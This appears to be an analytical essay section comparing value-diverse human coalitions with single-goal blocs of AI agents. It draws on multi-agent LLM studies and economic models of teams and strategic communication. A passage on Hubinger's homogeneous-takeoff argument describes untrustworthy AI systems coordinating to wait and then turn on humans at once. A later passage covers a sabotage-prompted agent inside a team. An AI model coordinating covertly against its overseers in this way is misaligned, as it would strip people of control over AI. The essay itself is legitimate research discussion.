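A bloc that wanted to lower the correlation between its copies would need to know what to vary. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares two measures of how much models differ. The first measures how much their answers to open-ended prompts differ in meaning. The second is meant to capture differences in the process that produced the text, regardless of the text's meaning.

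The second measure relies on file compression. Let C(x) be the length of text x after a computer compresses it, and C(xy) the length of both texts compressed together. The distance between them is

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts each compress to 100 units and together compress to 110, the distance is 0.1, because the second text adds almost nothing new. If together they compress to 190, the distance is 0.9. The researchers then adjusted for how often each character appears, so the measure would reflect the order of the characters and not just their frequency.

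They collected open-ended responses from 38 models and compared every pair. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs that were further apart on the compression measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, after controls for ability and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22. In the most distant fifth of pairs, the excess of shared wrong answers over chance was about half what it was in the closest fifth. When pairs were grouped by differences in meaning instead, the excess was nearly the same in the closest fifth (0.141) and the most distant (0.139).

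If this holds for agents in a bloc, telling copies to take different positions would make them sound more varied without making their mistakes more independent, which would be a problem for a bloc that relied on appointed critics. But the association is modest, and the researchers compared existing models instead of changing a model and observing the effect. They suggest comparing agents' whole set-ups, including their instructions, memory and tools, but haven't tested whether varying these has the same benefit.

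### Semantic collapse

Any variety a bloc creates also has to last once its copies start talking to each other. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three AI agents converse for up to 1,000 rounds with no task or outside information. The researchers represented the meaning of each stretch of conversation as a list of numbers, which they used to measure how far the conversation had moved. The agents kept using new words, but the range of what they talked about narrowed, and the conversation soon stopped moving far from where it had begun. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. Human discussions on Reddit about matching topics, cut to the same length, ranged considerably more widely.

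The researchers tried 13 remedies, including more agents, different personas, mixed model families, random interruptions and training that rewarded diversity. None reliably widened the range of meaning within a conversation. Setting the "temperature", which makes word choice more random, to its highest level increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 model about 36-fold, but the measure of semantic diversity within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for diversity made separate conversations differ, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

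This result is evidence that a bloc won't get new ideas just by letting its copies talk to one another, but it is weaker evidence about copies that have work to do. The agents in the study had no goal, and nothing from the outside world corrected or surprised them, whereas agents competing for influence would see experiments fail and rivals respond. The researchers say they didn't test whether such systems can make discoveries. They also tried each remedy only three times per model, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Evans and colleagues found that simulated debates help reasoning models on hard problems, which suggests that a clear task makes a difference.

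Mixing models from different families did not prevent the collapse, so a coalition that replaced one model with several might gain little in this setting. A single agent continuing its own text levelled off in the same way, which suggests that conformity among agents isn't the main cause. Still, the models didn't all settle on the same themes. For example, two drifted towards collectivist themes and two towards individualist ones. Keeping teams apart might therefore preserve some variety that would be lost if they talked to each other.

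### Blind spots

A bloc can measure how often its copies are wrong on the same questions only when the answers are known. Nobody knows the answers in time for questions that might decide a contest, such as how a rival will react to a new weapon.

Suppose a bloc's plans contain 100 serious mistakes, and 30 of them come from a blind spot that every copy shares. If another copy acts as critic, it catches 90% of the ordinary mistakes and none of the shared ones, which leaves 37. A second such critic leaves 30.7, and adding more copies can never bring the total below 30. An outsider who catches only half of all mistakes, but doesn't share the blind spot, would cut the 37 to about 18.

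The bloc may also be unable to detect its copies' shared blind spot. After two rounds of criticism, the copies would find almost no mistakes, just as they would if the plans were nearly perfect. An opponent who discovered the blind spot could use it against every copy at once.

The outsider in this example could share the bloc's values, as long as it thinks differently. A bloc could build one by training a new model from scratch on different data with different methods. But this might also give the model a different goal, since no one yet knows how to train an AI model and be sure what goal it will end up with. The bloc would face its own version of the alignment problem. Small changes to a copy would probably preserve its goal but might not remove the blind spot, and changes large enough to remove it could also alter the goal. A bloc that solved this problem could have both unity and independent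 judgement. One that hadn't might prefer to stay uniform, which may be the best reason to think that the fourth premise is partly true.

### When the coalition uses the same models

The coalition may have the same weakness. If a farmer and an angler ask the same AI model how high the river will rise, they will get the same forecast, with the same error, even if they disagree about salmon.

Suppose each member's estimate is a weighted average of the AI model's forecast, with weight w, and the member's own judgement, with weight 1 − w. If all these errors are equally large and independent of one another, the correlation between two members' errors is

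ρ = w² / [w² + (1 − w)²]

The correlation is about 0.06 at w = 0.2, 0.5 at w = 0.5, and 0.94 at w = 0.8. With a correlation that high, a coalition of any size would judge about as well as a single member. Members might have good reason to rely on the model that much if its forecasts were much better than their own. Each member would then be more accurate, but the coalition would lose most of the independence that was supposed to be its advantage.

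Using several models helps, but less than it would if their rankings were independent. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used AI to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from 20, about 20% of applicants had no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have had no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003).

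An applicant to 20 firms with randomly chosen models therefore had about the same chance of an interview as an applicant to between five and six independent firms. Some of the models' agreement may be justified, because some applicants are unsuitable. But the same process could lead every member of a coalition to overlook the same promising strategy, and their 20 separate reviews would seem to confirm one another.

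Members can remedy this by choosing different models, keeping some data private and recording their own estimates before they consult an AI. Some would have to accept a worse model for the sake of the group. Members who distrust one another may use different models without being asked, because a country that fears its ally's software has a reason to build its own. Differences in values could then produce cognitive diversity indirectly, but only in a coalition whose members duplicate expensive work and don't fully trust one another.

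### Will everyone use the same AI?

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the most advanced AI systems would probably all be much alike. He calls this a homogeneous takeoff, "takeoff" being the period when AI becomes far more capable. He expects training a model to take much more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first advanced system can run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that system than to train their own. Those that do train their own will copy what has already worked, because a failed attempt would be so expensive. If developers use the first system to help build the next, its characteristics are likely to carry over.

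His conclusion challenges the assumption that a coalition and a bloc would compete at all. If AI systems are alike in whether they pursue the goals people intend, then either nearly all of them will or nearly all of them won't. A coalition of people with trustworthy AI would therefore rarely exist at the same time as a bloc of untrustworthy AI. If the systems were all untrustworthy, their similarity would also help them coordinate, and they could wait and turn on everyone at once. A value-diverse coalition that relied on them would then have to fight them without the AI it had depended on.

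A reader of Hubinger's argument replied that one should always ask what is homogeneous. Systems could share a learning algorithm but be fine-tuned on different data, and their goals might depend on that data. Even identical systems can conflict if each cares about itself or its own user, as identical twins can fight over an inheritance. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less once a system is general enough to do all the tasks people want, because adapting it to one of them is then unlikely to change what it is fundamentally trying to do.

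This disagreement affects how easily a bloc could diversify. If Hubinger is right, a bloc can fine-tune its copies for different jobs without much risk to their shared goal, though the copies may also keep their blind spots. If his critic is right, fine-tuning can change more, and the copies in a bloc that used it freely might no longer share a goal.

So far, his prediction about licensing has held up less well than his prediction about imitation. Twelve developers produced the 15 models in the Colombian law test, so many organisations trained their own. But accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as one would expect if the companies learned from one another and trained on similar text. These studies compared mistakes on multiple-choice questions, and none measured whether the models' goals were alike.

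People are the most obvious source of errors that don't come from AI models, at least until they do most of their thinking with AI. A coalition of people already has this source. A bloc of AI systems could hire people, but they would have their own values, and the bloc would have to wonder what they were leaving out, as the council did about its adviser.

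## What happens when AI agents with different values work together?

Researchers can use AI agents to separate differences in values from differences in knowledge, which usually occur together in human groups. They can run many copies of one base model, give the copies different values through their instructions, and keep everything else the same.

### Communities with mixed values

In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B. The agents' values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include power, security, tradition and benevolence. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, and groups them into four broader categories.

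To give the agents these values, the researchers generated 84 ethical dilemmas and had a language model write stories in which someone's response to a dilemma reflected a particular value. A second model threw out the implausible stories. The agents then read the remaining stories and described their own values.

Each community had 25 rounds of free conversation, in which agents invited one another to chat. Then every agent proposed two rules for governing the community, and the agents briefly discussed the proposals. In uniform communities, all the agents' values came from one of Schwartz's four categories. In balanced communities, the agents' values covered all four, and agents in control communities were assigned no values.

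Balanced communities scored highest on an index that combined the depth of conversation, the quality of the rules and "safety resilience". Uniform communities came second and control communities last. Larger communities also scored higher, though going from 10 agents to 30 helped less than going from 4 to 10. Giving each agent two neighbouring values instead of one produced 20–30% more high-quality rules. These agents also linked cliques of like-minded agents, much like the people in the middle of Gaus's chains.

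The researchers also classified the rules by political philosophy. In the control communities, nearly 90% of rules were "Rousseauian", meaning they emphasised consensus and harmony. In communities whose agents had assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were "Lockean", meaning they emphasised individual rights and fair procedures. But a community can have assigned values without having diverse ones, so this difference is weak evidence about diversity, and the comparison between balanced and uniform communities is more relevant.

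Even that comparison doesn't show that balanced communities would compete better. The agents had no task to complete and no rival, and the index measured how they talked and what rules they suggested. A community whose members care about more things will discuss more things, so diversity alone may raise its score on the index.

Huang and colleagues also didn't run every combination of conditions, and they repeated only some of those they ran. They announce three stages but describe two, neither of which clearly tests safety resilience. In the abstract, they report that extreme diversity causes instability, but in the results section they describe scores that keep rising with diversity, only more slowly. A coalition should limit its diversity if the abstract is right, but not necessarily if the results section is.

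### Do agents hold the values they are given?

Telling an agent what to value doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested this with about 1,200 agents modelled on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each agent had a position on two scales, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. Pairs of agents then debated topics such as water limits for farmers, and another language model judged which values they had expressed.

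| Model | Agents that expressed their assigned values at the start | The same, without demographic details | Agents whose values later drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

The agents rarely changed the values they expressed, but more than half the time these weren't the values the researchers had assigned. Agents matched their assigned values better when their instructions left out details such as age, religion and job, although the researchers tried this with only 82 agents. Perhaps a model told to play an elderly farmer expresses the values it associates with elderly farmers instead of the ones it was assigned.

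The errors also distorted the mix of values. Agents with middling positions on both scales made up 19.8% of the assigned population but only 6.6% to 13.0% of the final one, depending on the model. If the same happened in a coalition, it would lose the moderates who carry ideas between its camps. Agents instructed to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of expressing the wrong values, a concern for any experiment in which agents have to negotiate. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate because judging values from a conversation is subjective.

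Measuring a model's values is also difficult. In *STONIC* (2026), universalism ranks second among Schwartz's ten values with one testing method and ninth with another, though the samples differ in size. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' values vary widely when a question is uncertain but are hard to correct. Survey results may therefore be a poor predictor of what an agent would do in a contest.

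### How much agents differ

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, compared the diversity of AI agents' values with that of human societies. They had 18 models play typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand and answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey. If two agents give answers xₖ and yₖ to question k, and Δₖ is the largest possible difference on that question, the distance between the agents is

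100 × √[Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²] / √[ΣΔₖ²]

If every question had four options, two agents whose answers were always one option apart would have a distance of 33, and two whose answers were always at opposite extremes would have a distance of 100. A group's value diversity is the average distance over all pairs of its agents.

The majority answers in the five countries scored 44.07 for diversity. The most diverse group of agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12, and the least diverse, running on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 20.44. Better models weren't reliably more diverse. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, below the older GPT-5 mini at 31.43.

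The human figure leaves out disagreement within each country, so five individual people would probably differ even more. The agents' scores include randomness in how models answer, which alone produced scores between 7 and 15. The squares of random and real differences roughly add up, so removing a random difference of 15 from the top score would still leave about 33.

Mixing models added little. The researchers checked all 1.9 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries, and the best raised the top score by 1.65 points, about a fifth of the gap with humans. Some of that gain may be luck, because they picked the best of so many combinations. Adding more agents widened the gap with humans.

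Every group the researchers tested became even less diverse when each agent saw the others' answers before answering again, by 1.27 points on average. Over five rounds, some groups levelled off and others continued to converge, but none returned to its original diversity. The loss is small, however, and the agents' answers generally moved slightly closer to the real majority answers in their own countries, so some of the lost diversity may have been error.

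Xu and colleagues also asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 to vote for four of 13 public projects, in areas such as health, security and culture. A group with high value diversity spread its votes over a wider range of projects than a group with low diversity. The two groups represented different countries, so the researchers don't claim that diversity caused the difference. We would expect agents with different values to vote for different projects, and the experiment doesn't show whether the wider spread was a better use of the money.

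These results suggest that if a coalition's members send AI agents to negotiate for them, the agents might disagree less than the people they represent and easily reach a deal that those people would later refuse to keep.

### When conditions change

Some disagreement can help agents deal with a changing environment. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones responding to disasters on a 10 × 10 grid. The drones could have different roles. For example, a medical drone gave priority to casualties, while a logistics drone worried about transport costs. After a discussion, the drones either voted on one place for the whole team to go or each decided separately. The table gives the share of disasters that they contained within two rounds of becoming severe:

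| How often conditions changed | Team vote | Separate decisions, identical instructions | Separate decisions, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 77.1% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| Moderately often | 62.8% | 86.5% | 96.9% |
| Constantly | 63.9% | 86.8% | 95.8% |
| Overall | 67.9% | 89.2% | 95.2% |

In the main experiment, teams with low, medium and high diversity of roles did on average 27 percentage points better than teams that voted. Teams with identical instructions already did 21 points better than the voting teams, so most of the improvement came from letting drones decide separately. The vote was also a weak alternative because it sent every drone to the same place. A single-goal bloc could agree on a plan that sends each drone somewhere different.

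Different roles seem to have added about six points overall, and only when conditions changed at least moderately often. When conditions rarely changed, teams with identical instructions did slightly better, though Wu and Ito ran each setting only five times, so the difference could be chance. The drones did best when they disagreed moderately about where to go, and worse when they agreed completely or hardly at all. But teams with conflicting roles did as well as teams with two or three roles that differed without conflicting, at about 97%, so conflicting roles didn't cause enough disagreement to hurt performance here.

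The drones' roles are more like a division of labour than a difference in final goals. A medical drone and a logistics drone have different priorities, but the researchers judged both by how many disasters the team contained. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a bloc can create useful variety by giving its members different jobs.

### Which values help a community survive

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents under much more pressure. Their simulated community, CIVA, starts with 25 GPT-4o agents, which work in three factories and divide what they produce. Agents can also explore, give each other resources or attack each other. Each agent uses about one unit of resources a day and dies if it runs out. The factories start with a combined capacity of 25 units a day but never run at full efficiency, so at that capacity they can't support all 25 agents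 indefinitely.

The researchers told all the agents in each community to embrace or reject one of Schwartz's values and tracked how many survived. Communities that rejected benevolence or security quickly collapsed. Those that embraced power or stimulation stayed small, and those that rejected tradition did better than usual.

Another experiment varied the share of agents with a given instruction from 0% to 100% to create communities with mixed values. Survival tended to improve as more agents embraced benevolence or rejected tradition, so uniform communities tended to do better than mixed ones. A community's prospects could also worsen abruptly, as happened when the share of agents that rejected benevolence reached about 25%.

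Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many members a community could lose before it was likely to collapse. It could lose about 19 when agents had no instructions about values, but only about 5 when they rejected benevolence. Embracing power kept the population down, but rejecting it reduced the number a community could lose to about 11. A moderate interest in power may be best, though a community whose members all had a moderate interest might do as well as a mixed one.

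Benevolence may have mattered so much because resources were scarce and agents could attack each other, and Zhang and colleagues warn against applying the results to richer or better-governed societies. More importantly, benevolence affects how agents treat one another, while a final goal is what they want resources for. An agent that wants to restore salmon rivers and one that wants to build cathedrals could both be benevolent. The results suggest that a coalition should worry more about members who would exploit the others than about how many final goals its members have.

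### Mixed teams and their best members

Agents don't always make good use of their differences even when they want the same thing. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss questions from standard tests for four rounds. They compared each team's score with what it would have scored by always choosing a correct answer when at least one member had it:

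| Test | Team | Team told which member was the expert | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 85.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 74.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields) | 29.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% |

The teams fell short of the last column by 8.1% on MMLU Pro and 37.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. That column is a demanding standard because the best member changes from question to question and may only have guessed correctly. A team can fall short of it without doing worse than its best model would have done alone over the whole test. The teams did at least match their members' average.

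An exercise in which one agent had all the expertise gives clearer evidence. Each team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht, and one agent received expert reasoning about every item. The team's ranking had 56% more error than the expert's own, and telling the team who the expert was didn't help. Human teams in earlier studies matched their expert once they knew who it was.

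The agents did badly because they compromised. In a similar exercise set on the moon, an expert argued against moving a heater up the list, partly because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but still suggested moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. If one member is exactly right and the others all make the same error, averaging their answers leaves three quarters of the error in a team of four and seven eighths in a team of eight. Consistent with this, larger teams fell further behind their expert.

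Compromise also protected teams. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, it did little damage. A coalition that worked this way would be hard to mislead from inside but would waste much of its best members' knowledge. Members with different values would probably compromise even more, because each would want its own goal to influence the result and would have more reason to suspect the expert's motives.

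Other experiments also found losses in mixed or larger teams. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested six pairings of different models, and each pair scored lower than its better model did when paired with a copy of itself. The paper presents this as proof that the effect can occur, not as a measure of its usual size. In a conference abstract, Qiu reports that pairs of GPT-4o agents asked more varied questions about puzzles than single agents did but discovered fewer of the answers.

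A single-goal bloc would have coordination problems too. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents that shared the same model and instructions. As the groups grew, agents created more subtasks and raised more objections, but they didn't increase their efforts to combine the results at the same rate. The groups did better when the researchers made agents stop and combine their work whenever this imbalance became too large. A bloc could use the same remedy without having to settle any disagreement about goals.

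### The missing contest

No known experiment has had a value-diverse group compete with a single-goal group for resources. CIVA's agents compete, but only within one community. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tests whether mixed coalitions outperform uniform ones, but its agents differ in their skill at mathematics, facts and logic, and they answer questions instead of competing with a rival bloc. For each skill, it also gives a coalition the score of its best member at that skill, which favours mixed coalitions.

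Researchers could run the missing experiment by placing two communities like CIVA's in the same world, where they would compete for the same factories. To separate values from methods, they would need four kinds of group:

| | Similar methods | Varied methods |
|---|---|---|
| One final goal | Uniform bloc | Bloc that assigns its members different methods |
| Several final goals | Coalition whose members work alike | Coalition whose members work differently |

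If coalitions whose members had different values but used the same methods beat blocs with one goal and one method, differences in values would help in their own right. If blocs that assigned their members different methods did just as well as the coalitions, a bloc wouldn't need different values to get that benefit.

The groups should have the same starting resources, average ability and amount of computing. Computing matters because, according to The Decoder, a Stanford study found that single agents did at least as well as teams on multi-step reasoning when both had the same computing budget. Researchers should also test each of the coalition's goals as the bloc's only goal. Otherwise, a bloc might win because its goal was useful, as benevolence was in CIVA, and not because its members agreed. The goals should concern what agents want resources for, and researchers should test both compatible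 and conflicting sets of goals.

Before the contest, the researchers would have to check that the agents pursue their assigned goals. They could let agents spend scarce resources on different projects and see which projects they choose. Without this check, a coalition that looks diverse might contain agents that all pursue much the same goals.

The contest also needs a rule for dividing resources. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) includes a game in which each agent receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. This rule is simple, but the result would depend heavily on how the coalition divided its winnings. Suppose four coalition members bid against a bloc that acts as one bidder, and each bidder pays its own bid and tries to maximise its gain after paying. If each coalition member keeps what its own bid wins, there are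 five equal bidders, and the coalition gets 80% of the resources but spends four fifths of the value of those resources on bids. If the members divide their winnings equally, each pays the full cost of raising its bid but receives only a quarter of the extra winnings, so they bid less and the coalition gets only 20%. Neither result reflects better judgement or search, so researchers would have to test several ways of sharing.

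Researchers should vary how often conditions change, since different roles helped Wu and Ito's drones only when conditions changed often enough. They should also let the bloc offer coalition members separate deals, because a contest without that option would hide one of the coalition's main weaknesses.

Testing this would take many runs. If a coalition's true win rate against an equally large bloc were 55%, researchers would need about 780 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level. With only five contests between evenly matched groups, one side or the other would win all five by chance about 6% of the time.

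Finally, some of the coalitions should include people. Agents that share a base model tend to share its mistakes, so a contest between AI agents alone could underestimate a human coalition's advantage in judgement. It could also underestimate how hard it is for people with different goals to work together.

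## When do coordination costs outweigh the gains?

Variety can both help and hinder a group. Alesina and La Ferrara (2005) describe this trade-off in multi-ethnic societies, where a mix of abilities, experiences and cultures may lead to innovation, but conflicting preferences can lead to bad policies or even civil war. Models of firms and teams let us calculate this trade-off.

### What agreement does for a firm

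Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, treats a company's culture as its shared beliefs and values, and asks what happens when two firms with different cultures merge. He finds that shared beliefs lead people to delegate more, monitor less, put in more effort, coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time trying to influence one another. But they also lead people to experiment less and gather less information.

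The benefits of value diversity and its coordination costs have much the same source. A manager who expects a colleague to choose as she would has little reason to check the colleague's decision. But if they are both confident of the same answer, they also have little reason to test it.

Differences in values may bring most of these costs but few of the benefits. A manager may hesitate to delegate to someone with different beliefs or different aims. But the gain in information comes mainly from differences in beliefs, as the example of the council's advisers showed.

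### Fitting together or covering more ground

Whether a team should be uniform also depends on the kind of work it does. *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat 1998, a working paper later published as *Should a team be homogeneous?*, 2002) distinguishes two cases. Actions are complements if one person's action is worth more when a colleague does more of the same, and substitutes if it is worth less.

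When two tasks are complements, a firm does better if its managers make the same errors than if their errors are independent. In one of Prat's examples, a firm has two divisions, each of which makes half of a product. Suppose the firm can sell 100 units, and each manager's forecast is equally likely to be 90 or 110. If the managers have the same training and always make the same error, the firm sells 90 units half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 95. If their errors are independent, both forecast 110 only a quarter of the time. The firm sells 90 units the rest of the time, so its average falls to 92.5, even though it makes as many parts on average.

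The opposite is true when a team is searching. In another of Prat's examples, two researchers divide their time between two fields, only one of which is promising. Their chance of success is the square root of the share of their combined time that they spend in the promising field. Suppose each researcher has a clue that is right 70% of the time. Two who trained at the same university get the same clue, and they do best by spending about 84% of their time on the field it points to, which gives them a 76% chance of success. Two who trained at different universities get independent clues and can raise the chance to 80%.

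Prat proves both results in a general form. When actions are complements, some uniform team is always at least as good as any mixed one. When they are substitutes, some mixed team is at least as good as any uniform one, as long as no single type of worker is clearly the best and the team gains nothing from gambling. This may be why armies train their officers in a few schools, while university departments hire from many. *Diversity in teams* (Dong, Mayskaya and colleagues, 2023) studies how the best level of diversity changes between these extremes.

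A contest over AI would involve some work that requires people to coordinate closely, such as defending a network or keeping a secret, and some that requires them to look in different places, such as searching for new technologies or unnoticed threats. A coalition could use teams with similar values for the first kind and teams with different values for the second.

However, Prat's workers differ only in what they know and notice. They have no conflicting interests, so they always have a reason to share information. This describes a bloc better than a coalition, and a bloc could get the same kind of diversity by training its researchers in two different ways. The model therefore shows when cognitive diversity is worth having, but not why a coalition should want different goals as well.

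### Escaping a bad routine

Variety can also help a group abandon an outdated practice. In *Challenging Conformity*, Kets and Sandroni (2015) model people who want to make the same choice as a colleague but have to guess what the colleague will do. Each person has a first impulse, shaped by their background, and uses it to predict the other person's. For example, after the telephone companies Sprint and Nextel merged in 2005, employees accustomed to Sprint's rigid rules approached situations differently from those accustomed to Nextel's looser culture.

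Suppose two colleagues, without talking to each other, each have to choose between an old system and a new one. If both choose the new system, each gets 5, and if both choose the old one, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose the new system gets −1 and the other gets 0.

Let Q be the chance that the two have the same impulse. Someone whose impulse is to keep the old system, and who expects the other person to act on impulse, can expect Q from keeping it. Switching is worth

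5(1 − Q) − Q = 5 − 6Q

Switching is therefore better only if Q is below 5/7 (about 71%). In a uniform team with Q = 90%, everyone follows their impulse. If half of the impulses favour the old system, each person gets 2.65 on average. In a mixed team with Q = 60%, nobody can predict their teammate well enough to make the old system worth keeping, so everyone switches and gets 5.

The mixed team does worse when the two systems are equally good. If a match on either system is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, everyone in both teams follows their impulse. The uniform team then averages 0.9 and the mixed team 0.6. With these payoffs, the mixed team is better overall if there is more than about an 11% chance that the new system is the superior kind. Kets and Sandroni conclude more generally that uniform teams are best in stable environments and diverse teams in changeable ones.

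Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company Culture Too Strong?* (2015), an account of related work by the same economists, gives IBM as an example. IBM's strong culture served it well early in the twentieth century, but the company was unprepared for change by the early 1990s. According to the account, groups with strong cultures also tend to become more uniform over time, because people who fit in are more likely to join.

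In this model, a mixed team wins because its members can't predict one another, even if they know no more than a uniform team does. Copies of the same AI might predict one another very well and so get stuck more easily. But team members in this model can't talk before they choose. If copies with the same goal could talk, and one said it was switching, the others would have little reason to doubt it.

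Kets and Sandroni also leave out conflicts of interest. Everyone in their model agrees that the new system is better, but members of a value-diverse coalition might not. If the new system would flood the river valley, the angler might welcome it and the farmer might refuse to use it.

### Why members shade their reports

Conflicting aims also affect what members tell one another. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows something a decision maker doesn't, and the two want somewhat different decisions. The adviser can make any claim without penalty, and nobody can check it.

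Suppose the next flood is equally likely to be any height from 0 to 10 metres. The council wants a barrier exactly as high as the flood, and its loss is the square of the error in metres. An adviser who knows the height wants a barrier 1 metre higher than the flood. If the council believed exact figures, the adviser would add a metre to each one. If the council then subtracted a metre, the adviser would add two, and so on, until the council could learn nothing from exact figures.

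A vaguer report can still be credible. In this example, if the adviser says only whether the flood will be above or below 3 metres, the council will build to the middle of that range, which is 6.5 or 1.5 metres. When the flood will be exactly 3 metres, the adviser wants a 4-metre barrier, which is equally far from both heights. The adviser prefers the 1.5-metre barrier for lower floods and the 6.5-metre barrier for higher ones, and so has no reason to lie.

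The table shows how the council's expected loss grows as the difference in aims increases. With no report at all, it would be 8.3.

| Difference in aims | Loss after the most informative credible report | Loss if the adviser chooses the height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 metres | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 1 metre | 3.1 | 1 |
| 2 metres | 6.1 | 4 |
| 3 metres | 8.3 | 9 |

Once the adviser's and the council's aims differ by 2.5 metres, the adviser can't say anything useful that the council should believe. Until the difference reaches about 2.9 metres, the council would do better to let the adviser choose than to listen and decide for itself. But it would then be giving the decision to someone with different aims, perhaps without knowing how different they are.

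Misreporting removes part of the gain from pooling judgements, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose ten members are equally accurate and their honest errors correlate at 0.4, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If the coalition can rely on only two of them to be honest, and knows which two, it has the equivalent of about 1.4. That is still slightly better than a bloc whose errors correlate at 0.8, which can never exceed 1.25 however large it is. With only one honest member, the coalition does worse than such a bloc.

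The coalition can protect itself by asking for data instead of conclusions, keeping a record of whose forecasts come true, or comparing the farmer's report with the angler's, since they have opposite reasons to exaggerate. These methods work well for river levels but less well for questions such as how much a member would sacrifice to stay in the coalition, because only that member knows the answer and may gain by misstating it. Members of a bloc who really share a goal don't have this problem.

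### A break-even calculation

One of the gains from variety is simple enough to compare directly with the cost of coordination. For large groups whose strategies have equal average returns and equal volatility σ, the growth formula implies that lower correlation makes the coalition grow faster by

(σ²/2)(ρ_bloc − ρ_coalition)

The next table shows this gain in percentage points a year. In both columns of results, the assumed correlation between strategies in the bloc is 0.8. In the coalition, it is 0.4 in the first column and 0.7 in the second. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these correlations for strategies in a contest over AI.

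| Volatility (σ) | Gain if ρ is 0.8 and 0.4 | Gain if ρ is 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 0.8 |

If coordination takes more than the break-even share of the coalition's resources each year, the bloc grows faster. At a volatility of 30% and correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, that share is 1.8%. At a volatility of 10% and the same correlations, it is only 0.2%.

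The first column of results probably overstates the benefit of value diversity. Members of a real coalition would also differ in knowledge and methods, and those differences might account for most of the fall in correlation. If differences in values reduce the correlation only from 0.8 to 0.7, the gain at a volatility of 30% is 0.45 points. If working time were the coalition's only resource, about nine hours of extra meetings per person in a 2,000-hour year would cancel that gain.

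Coordination costs also include lower returns, for example when members refuse to use an effective method. If c is the annual cost as a share of resources and μ is the average return, the coalition grows faster only if

(σ²/2)(ρ_bloc − ρ_coalition) > c + (μ_bloc − μ_coalition)

Better judgement or search would help the coalition by raising its average return. If it found strategies that returned one percentage point more each year than the bloc's, it could tolerate coordination costs one point higher. But if members' objections lowered its average return by two points, it would lose even in the case where lower correlation is worth 1.8 points and there are no coordination costs.

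### Lotteries, shared proceeds and votes

A coalition can try to lower these costs. Besides lotteries and shared proceeds, Christiano suggests voting, and he considers the problem of disunity bounded.

In a lottery, members pool their resources and let chance decide whose goal they will serve. This could end the disagreements for good, because the winner makes all later decisions. However, the coalition then has only one goal, like the bloc it competes against, and loses any advantage it had from value diversity.

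A member who mainly wants one river restored would also need a large gain from pooling before accepting a lottery. Suppose ten members have 10 units each, and pooling would multiply the total by k. A member who values every unit equally gains from the lottery if k is above 1, but one whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their resources gains only if k is above 10.

Dividing the proceeds suits both members better, since each gains from an equal share whenever k is above 1. It also lets them keep their different goals while working on a common plan. But they have to agree on the plan and trust whoever holds the proceeds to share them.

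Voting lets the coalition act without unanimous consent, but only if the losers accept the result. Majority decisions may also keep changing, as the council's choice between the barrier, the wetland and the weir showed. The coalition could reduce both problems by voting only on decisions that must be made jointly and leaving the rest to individual members.

Whether the loss from disunity is bounded depends partly on how often it recurs. Suppose the coalition starts with 99% of all resources and otherwise grows as fast as the bloc. If it loses half of its resources once, it still has 98% of what remains. If disunity instead slows its growth by one percentage point a year, it has about 98% of all resources after 50 years but only 40% after 500. Christiano's view is easier to accept if coordination mainly involves setting up institutions once than if members have to renegotiate every year.

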